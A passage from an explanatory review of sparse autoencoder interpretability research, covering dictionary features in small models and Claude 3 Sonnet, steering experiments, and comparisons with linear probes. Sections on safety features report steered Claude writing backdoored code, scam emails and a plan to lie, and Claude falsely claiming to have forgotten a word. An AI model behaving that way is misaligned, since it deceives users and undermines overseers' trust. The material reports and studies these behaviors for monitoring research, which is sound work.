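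Splitting also changes which words features promote. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Features can also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the divisions do not form a neat tree.

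Bricken and colleagues thought that the model itself probably has clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one general feature. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, compares dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution at which we see the model. On this view, a small dictionary describes the model coarsely but accurately.

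But the sparsity penalty could also create some of these divisions. Suppose the model represents "the" and physics as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. If the dictionary has a feature for each, the penalty is 2λ when both are active. A single feature for "the" in physics could point along their sum, which has length √2, and the penalty would be only about 1.4λ. Training would then favor the combined feature even though the model represents the two separately.

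Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility but believed that at least some of the combined features were real. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its logits could only be the sum of what each one promotes. A combined feature can promote the nouns that follow "the" in physics more sharply than that sum can. But one of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features for "the", and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no correct number of features. If so, it would be unclear what a complete list of features had to contain, which would make it harder to base safety claims on one.

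### Comparing separately trained models

Like the four features in the table, many other features had a counterpart in the second transformer. For each feature in the first dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in the second whose strengths were most similar across about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way.

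Features that are active on the same tokens do not always have the same calculated effect on the logits. One pair of features responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, in citations where a period comes next. Their activity has a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the period, but they differ on thousands of tokens that were already so unlikely that the difference hardly matters. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effects on tokens that actually came next, features with similar activity mostly had similar effects.

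Bricken and colleagues took these matches between the two transformers as evidence that features are more than a by-product of one training run. However, both transformers had the same design and learned from the same text. Researchers have since studied whether SAEs trained separately on the same model learn the same features. Bricken and colleagues also pointed to similar features in other studies, including a base64 neuron that Anthropic had found in a different kind of one-layer model.

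### Results from other small models

Huben and colleagues reached similar results at about the same time, with larger models that Anthropic had not trained. They used two public models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers), and applied SAEs mainly to the residual stream. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of this team, estimates that, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors, Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 parameters, while the Pythia models had 19 million and 300 million. Anthropic trained its SAEs on more data, 8 billion tokens compared with the other team's 10 million or so. The two teams ran their experiments independently, but both built on an idea from an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues.

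Huben and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations and GPT-3.5 predict activity from them. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored far higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, or the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. The scores were also modest, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

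Their most useful addition was a test on a specific task. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should predict "Bob". Huben and colleagues also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the features' strengths. They then went back to the original sentence and changed a chosen set of features to their strengths in the other version:

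x′ = x + Σ (gⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j in the original sentence, gⱼ its strength in the version with "Vanessa", and dⱼ its direction. The sum covers only the chosen features. In the layer of Pythia-410M that they highlight, editing these features brought the model's predictions close to those for "Vanessa" with fewer and smaller changes than editing along PCA directions. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The sparse features therefore isolated what mattered for the task better than the alternatives did, although nobody had trained them for it.

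Other results were weaker. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means that predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. The increase means the SAE had lost a good deal of information. On MLP layers, many features died, sometimes leaving fewer live features than neurons. Huben and colleagues also found that accuracy declined smoothly as they increased sparsity. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into features, the same doubt that feature splitting raises.

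Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments Bricken and colleagues published with their study, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. Many of the features were again interpretable, and about 92% of them were spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of the features in the dictionary were active very rarely, and Nanda could not interpret them.

### What one layer could not show

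The direct route from the MLP to the output made the tests on the Arabic feature unusually easy to interpret. In a deeper model, later layers transform what a feature contributes, and its effect may depend on what else is active. Bricken and colleagues noted that this direct route also makes a one-layer model more likely to represent concepts as directions, so the finding might not carry over to deeper models. The Pythia results gave them some confidence that it would.

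A single MLP also cannot contain a circuit in which one feature feeds another in a later layer. Bricken and colleagues found features that interact only through the text the model writes. In names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature activates on capital letters and promotes an underscore. Once the model has written the underscore, a second feature activates and promotes more capitals. These interactions reveal little about how a larger model reasons before it writes anything. The model was also too weak to show whether a dictionary would contain features for deception or the other behavior that worried safety researchers.

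Anthropic wrote in its summary that the main obstacle was now "engineering rather than science", but the engineering was daunting. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the language model itself. Adding features would not necessarily help either, since most features in the very wide dictionaries were nearly dead, according to a later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at the time was whether the method could work on state-of-the-art models at all.

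## Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized Claude model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the exact version that Anthropic was serving to customers. Their report, which was not posted to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026, describes features far more abstract than those of the one-layer model and contains the first catalogue of potentially safety-relevant features in a Claude model. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of features per dimension of its residual stream.

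### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also suspected that features are often spread across several layers, a problem they call cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on a single MLP layer would capture only part of such a feature. The residual stream combines the parts from all earlier layers, but it still lacks any part that a later layer adds.

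The cost of training an SAE is proportional to the number of features m times the number of training steps t:

C ∝ m × t

With a fixed budget C, a larger dictionary therefore has to learn from less data. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of m and t to find which reached the lowest loss at each budget. That loss fell approximately as a power of C. The best m and the best t also grew as powers of C, with m growing somewhat faster. The two exponents have to add up to 1 because m × t has to match the budget. If they were 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, the best use of 100 times as much compute would be to train about 16 times as many features for about 6 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues used these trends, known as scaling laws, to choose the number of steps for their largest dictionary.

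This only helps if a lower loss means better features. Anthropic had run the same analysis on a four-layer model a month earlier and warned that the connection might break down at sufficient scale. Templeton and colleagues had already seen it fail in one case. A penalty based on the tanh function improved the usual measurements but made the features less interpretable, and they did not know why. (Anthropic later adopted a tanh penalty anyway.)

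They trained three dictionaries on text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data:

| Features | Dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, which in the largest is fewer than one in 100,000. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance, and researchers have since studied what the unexplained part contains. The share of dead features was disappointingly high, since nearly the same training method had left less than 1% dead in Anthropic's tests on small models. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

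### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic feature against a list of characters, but mentions of a bridge can't be defined that way, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about a thousand examples on which the feature was active. The grades ran from 0, if the feature was unrelated to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the text.

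Text that activated the feature strongly was almost always about the bridge, while text that activated it weakly might be about a similar bridge, another San Francisco landmark or a monument elsewhere. The model may use the strength of activation to represent how close something is to the central idea. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong, and the grades are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

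Templeton and colleagues tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature depended on English by giving the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, leaving out any English in parentheses. In all six languages, the feature had the highest average strength of any in the dictionary.

The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some features are active on almost any picture, so Templeton and colleagues set aside those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most strongly active. The next two respond to places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers.

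These tests provide little evidence about how often the feature fails to activate on mentions of the bridge. Measuring that would require an unbiased sample of text about the bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to generate. Such samples are even harder to generate for more abstract concepts.

The researchers then changed the feature's strength while the model ran, a technique known as steering. They used the same kind of edit as Huben and colleagues, but set a single feature to a chosen strength at every token, expressed as a multiple of its highest strength in the SAE's training data. When asked about its physical form, Claude would normally reply that it has none. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's announcement.

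Most of the interesting results required steering at strengths outside the range seen in the data. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, whereas they changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Steering at ten times the maximum shows what kind of output a direction promotes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Anthropic's earlier work on the four-layer model is more relevant to that question. It found that setting a feature to zero or doubling it harmed that model's predictions more than expected by chance.

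Two days after the report, on May 23 according to *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic opened a 24-hour public demo of a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, recounts asking for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

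Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further, and called the change "precise" and "surgical". The change was precise in that it altered a single direction, but its effects were much broader, with the bridge turning up in answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic later measured the side effects of steering more systematically.

### Errors in code

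The one-layer model's features mostly reflected a shallow knowledge of text. To see whether Sonnet had features for more abstract ideas, Templeton and colleagues looked at computer code, where correctness is easier to define. They found a feature that was active when a variable called "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python function. It was also active on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence about walking directions. The feature responded to division by zero, to text passed to a function that needed a number, and to false assertions such as 1==2 as well. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

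The researchers then used the code error feature to steer the model. The prompt was a Python session in which a user defines a function that adds two numbers and calls it with 1 and 2. When the code was correct and they set the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model responded with an invented error message. When the code misspelled "right" as "rihgt" and they set the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model ignored the mistake and answered 3. When they also added an extra prompt symbol at the end, to suggest that the user was about to type a new line, the model rewrote the function without the mistake. This result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

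Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. It is active on the function name "bar" when "bar" adds its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplies them. It is also active when "bar" calls another function that does the adding, so it cannot be responding only to a plus sign in the definition of "bar". With this feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model said that a function that multiplied 1 and 2 returned their sum, and gave the output as 3.

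Templeton and colleagues picked these examples partly because they were easy to interpret. They also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to explain each one and then predict its activity from the explanation. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features. The features also did not simply duplicate neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

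### Features as steps in a calculation

If Sonnet uses features to work out its answers, switching off the relevant ones should change those answers. Templeton and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". To do so, it has to connect Bryant with California. The researchers set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's next choice among capitals. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

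Someone who looked only at the strongest features would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature was the 70th strongest on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. But running the model again for each active feature is slow. A faster method, called attribution, estimates the effect of a feature from its strength f, its direction d and the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the difference between the two scores changes as each entry of the activation changes:

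attribution = f × (g · d)

On this prompt and one other, a feature's measured effect had a correlation of about 0.81 with its attribution and 0.12 with its strength.

When Templeton and colleagues asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features no longer had much effect. The features' effects therefore depended on what was being asked, not just on the topic. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the important features only described the input or the output, and the researchers suspected that the interesting computation happened before or after the middle layer.

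### Which concepts have a feature

Feature splitting appeared in Sonnet too. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. For instance, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, with no counterpart in the smallest.

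To measure how much the dictionaries cover, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that were most active on the last token of each. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. In the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them.

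They then examined chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more often a concept's name appeared in text, the more likely it was to have a feature. If N is the number of live features in a dictionary, the chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below

1/N

For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. Adjusting for N made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

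If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a certain number of examples of a concept to learn it, training data must also grow in proportion to the number of live features. Because compute depends on the number of features times the number of training steps, ten times as many live features would then take roughly a hundred times as much compute.

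Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. His figure for Sonnet seems to count every feature in the largest dictionary, including dead ones.

The pattern complicates safety work because dangerous ideas may be rare in ordinary text. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's, because the two datasets were so similar. If the SAE's data matters, researchers could perhaps add more text about the subjects that worry them.

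A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own in the SAE, and the SAE's reconstruction may still preserve that concept through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous subject therefore doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of it.

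### Features related to safety

To find relevant features among the millions, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt on a subject, such as an AI pretending to be good, and looked at which features were most active. Adding more prompts on the same subject, and contrasting prompts on other subjects, helped exclude features that responded to punctuation or particular words. Automatic labels let them scan the results quickly.

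The paper's appendix lists about 90 features, most with labels written by Claude, under headings such as power-seeking, deception, bias, weapons of mass destruction and the dangers of AI. One feature responds to people who pretend to do things or lie about what they have done, and another to expressions of a desire to seize power. A third responds to *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips.

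They steered with some of these features and published examples of the results:

| Feature | Strength, as a multiple of its maximum | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | A program with a memory bug that attackers can sometimes exploit |
| Awareness of gender bias in professions | 5 | Sentences about a nurse that used only female pronouns |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Racist text, alternating with condemnations of itself |
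| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | A plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | A request for $1,000,000, in reply to a prompt it normally refused |

The unsafe code result is the easiest to check. Claude had to write C code that copied the text "Hello, World!", which has 13 characters, into a new block of memory. C adds an extra byte to mark the end of a text, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Claude normally reserved 14, but with the unsafe code feature turned up it reserved 13, so the last byte overwrote whatever came next in memory. It also left out the line that releases the memory afterwards. With a backdoor feature turned up, Claude wrote code that secretly opened a connection to the computer, and it named a variable "socket_backdoor".

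These features also respond to images. The unsafe code feature is active on pictures of people getting past security measures, and the backdoor feature is active on pictures of hidden cameras. Templeton and colleagues described this evidence as very preliminary but found it encouraging, because a safety check has to work in situations its designers did not anticipate, and features learned from text that discusses a danger might also activate on actual instances of it.

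A feature's label can be a poor guide to what steering will do. The gender feature is active on text that points out imbalances, such as the observation that most schoolteachers are women while most professors are men. Claude normally offered "he" as a pronoun for a nurse in some of its examples. With the feature turned up, it remarked that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession, but it also stopped offering "he", so steering did not simply make Claude more careful about stereotypes.

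Templeton and colleagues found several features related to concerns about power-seeking AI, including features for coups and betrayals, biding time while hiding strength, and self-improving AI. They wrote that such features do seem to cause the corresponding behavior, but the example they show is the secrecy feature.

Another experiment tried to detect deception that Claude already engaged in. When a user told Claude to forget a word, Claude agreed and then claimed to have forgotten it, which was impossible because the word was still in the text it was processing. Just before the false answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Setting this feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

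The experiment illustrates an advantage of dictionaries, since Templeton and colleagues say they might not have thought to look for internal conflict. But they already knew the answer was false. They did not test how often the feature is active when Claude is honest, or inactive when Claude is dishonest, and anyone using it as a lie detector would need to know both.

Templeton and colleagues also looked at which features were active when users asked Claude about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and left out those that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included those for ghosts and souls, being trapped, people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Claude could use a feature for dangerous AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless. They concluded that Claude's picture of itself draws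 on common ideas about AI, and that the features do not show it to be malicious or conscious.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives a similar warning about all the features, distinguishing between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Anthropic made the same point in its announcement, writing that the feature for sycophantic praise "doesn't mean that Claude will be sycophantic, but merely that it could be."

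The labels warrant some caution because they came from public web pages and other text that did not include Claude's conversations with users. A feature may therefore respond reliably to a character who lies in a film script but not respond when Claude misleads a user. Templeton and colleagues thought researchers should now study when these features are active, for instance during attempts to get around a model's safeguards or in models deliberately trained to deceive.

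### How far the dictionaries fell short

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They had no estimate of how many features there were and no way to tell when they had found them all. Covering every possible danger with a complete list of features was therefore not feasible, at least without a far more efficient method.

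"Scaling Monosemanticity" described several problems as fundamental. Nobody knew how to measure directly whether a dictionary's features explain the model. The L1 penalty made feature activations too small, which the researchers believed did significant harm. A dictionary for one layer also leaves out how attention moves information, and they expected the concepts involved in attention to overlap too, as the theory of superposition describes. They were "pretty persuaded" that this theory was useful but acknowledged that it was not well tested.

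"Scaling Monosemanticity" includes one small comparison between steering with SAE features and a simpler method. For seven concepts, the researchers took the average activation on one or two examples of the concept, subtracted the average on contrasting examples, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the SAE feature for two concepts. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature worked. However, the researchers had selected cases in which the feature was already known to work, and had given the simpler method very little data. They wrote that it might do as well or better with more examples.

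*EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), an Alignment Forum post published the day the report came out, compared the report with ten predictions made two weeks earlier. By Casper's count, it had achieved three of the ten things predicted. Casper praised the experiments but objected that most of the results were hand-picked demonstrations. In a better test, researchers would first decide which changes they wanted to make to a model, then see whether SAEs could make them as well as existing methods. Given the lack of such tests, Casper had begun to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work.

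One commenter replied that it was important to know whether the method worked on large models, and that independent researchers could not have run that experiment. This is a fair defense of the report as science, but it leaves open whether SAEs are better than the alternatives. Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have settled that either. They wrote that many features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their work had not shown that any were.

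## Features against simpler tools for detecting and steering behavior

Between October 2024 and May 2026, several teams ran the kind of test that Casper had called for, comparing SAEs with existing methods on two tasks that matter for safety. The tasks were detecting a concept in a model's activations, such as a user's harmful intent, and steering the model toward or away from a concept. Simpler methods that need no dictionary can do both, and they did better than SAEs in most of the comparisons.

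For detection, the main alternative is the linear probe. A probe gives each activation x the score

w · x + c

and training chooses the weights w and the number c so that examples with the concept score higher than examples without it. An SAE probe does the same with the feature strengths f in place of x, usually with only a few of the features. Researchers compare probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

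### Classifiers for dangerous biology questions

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared how well the two kinds of probe separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added biology text to the SAEs' training data so that the dictionaries would cover the subject well. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on a set of human prompts.

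The results depended on how the classifier combined the tokens of a prompt. A classifier can use the activation at the last token only, or the highest strength each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt. With the highest strengths, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic prompts. On the human prompts, raw activations did slightly better.

Features had their clearest advantage over raw activations on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. When a question about recovering from pneumonia was rewritten in text-message spelling, the raw-activation classifier changed its classification, while the feature classifier still labeled the question harmless.

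The team asked readers to treat this work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They called raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice where performance matters most.

### Harder tests, stronger baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page, and probed Google's Gemma-2-9B with public SAEs. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression (a linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, all working on raw activations.

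With so many methods and tasks, an SAE probe will sometimes win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve results on new examples for a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

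They had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a classifier that starts from meaningful features should need fewer examples and be less affected by errors in the data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

SAE probes also often generalized worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, carried over to six other languages, so researchers have to check each feature separately.

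Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why Anthropic had found a slight advantage for features. Anthropic's baseline took the highest value of each raw entry across the prompt, but single entries of the residual stream have no special meaning, so this tends to work poorly. They built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ proportional to exp(xₜ · q)

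Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the vectors q and v are learned in training, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's highest strength across the prompt raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use the new method too. Anthropic's biology task could be one of the few where features help, but its data was not available to check. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the team recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

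Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to the safety work it hoped they would support. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They made the examples deliberately confusing by adding jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) to some harmful requests and by including harmless prompts that contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training, and requests from different datasets.

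The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples as well. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fit the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. They wondered whether the SAEs had seen too few conversations, so they trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap.

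### Why a labeled probe can win

Some of the probe's advantage follows from the arithmetic. An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error e, so the part of the probe's score that depends on x is

w · x = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + … + fₘ(w · dₘ) + w · e

A linear probe therefore uses every active feature, weighted by how closely the feature's direction aligns with the probe's direction w, as well as the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE probe with 20 features uses only 20 of these terms. It can give them more weight to make up for the missing ones, but then it depends heavily on each feature and loses more accuracy when one fails to activate in French or under a new jailbreak.

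The SAE's error term contains information useful for detection. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that, on Sonnet, adding information from the error closed the gap in cases where features had done worse than raw activations. To their surprise, the error alone did about as well as the features. They suspected that shrinkage leaves a remnant of every feature in the error, but did not investigate.

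The probe also uses labels, so w is trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas an SAE's directions only have to reconstruct activations. Even in a perfect dictionary, "harmful intent" as the labelers understood it may not be a combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the SAE may have missed some relevant directions or learned them imperfectly, or that it may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. They could not tell which of these explained their result, and they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

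Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* for using SAEs to discover unknowns, add that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a classifier may learn faster from less information if that information is better organized. But that benefit should have appeared in the tests with two to a few dozen examples.

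### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet away from bias

Golden Gate Claude had shown that steering could change what a model talked about. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured whether steering could change behavior reliably and how much it damaged the model's abilities. The study steered with 29 features related to social bias and political views from the largest Sonnet dictionary, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. It measured bias with a standard set of questions covering nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability. It tested the model's abilities with two exams, one on general knowledge and one on medical research.

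For all 29 features, exam scores changed little at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range. The bridge feature demonstration had used a strength of 10. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made Sonnet choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. Turning a feature for multiple perspectives up to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the same questions. This feature and one for neutrality tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias.

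Other effects were hard to predict from the labels. Turning up the feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10%, so using it as a safeguard would have made the model worse by this measure. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by 3.9%. Anthropic notes that a feature's label is not guaranteed to match its effect on what the model writes.

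The estimates are noisy because the team sampled only ten answers per question. They also did not compare features with directions computed from labeled examples. In a small side experiment, prompts had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering, which would make an ordinary instruction a simpler way to get much the same result.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Turning up refusal features made the model refuse more safe prompts. It also lowered scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning, and refusals did not cause that drop, because the model never refused a test question.

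### AxBench and the reply to it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on equal terms. They drew sets of 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept. The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions, such as writing a poem, while working the concept into its answer. Another language model graded the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

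3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This punishes methods that force the concept into the text at the expense of sense. Each method could try several strengths, and Wu and colleagues scored it at the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept. The averages over two layers in each model were:

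| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

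Templeton and colleagues had thought that differences between averages might steer as well as or better than features if computed from more examples. With 144 examples, the difference beat the SAE feature.

Much of the SAE's poor detection score came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the feature, its AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92. But counting words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.91, so the detection task was not demanding. Picking a feature that detected better did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be good for producing it.

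Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings, and that better labels might improve the SAE's results. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They dropped rare tags, along with features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

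On several of the sites, features labeled this way scored about as well on AxBench as the LoRA models in the original study. Most of the improvement remained when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the check on each feature's effect, so finding the right labels seems to have mattered most. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores had also risen, perhaps because the new concepts were simpler.

The result shows that some SAE features steer far better than AxBench suggested. It is weaker evidence that a user could steer toward any concept they chose, because the method keeps only concepts with a well-matched feature. The LoRA scores were also measured on Wu and colleagues' concepts, not the new ones. The method also needs labeled data, which removes one of the main advantages of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for products, and describe it as a kind of controlled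 damage to the model. They think it is mainly useful in research, to confirm that a feature's label is right.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to label

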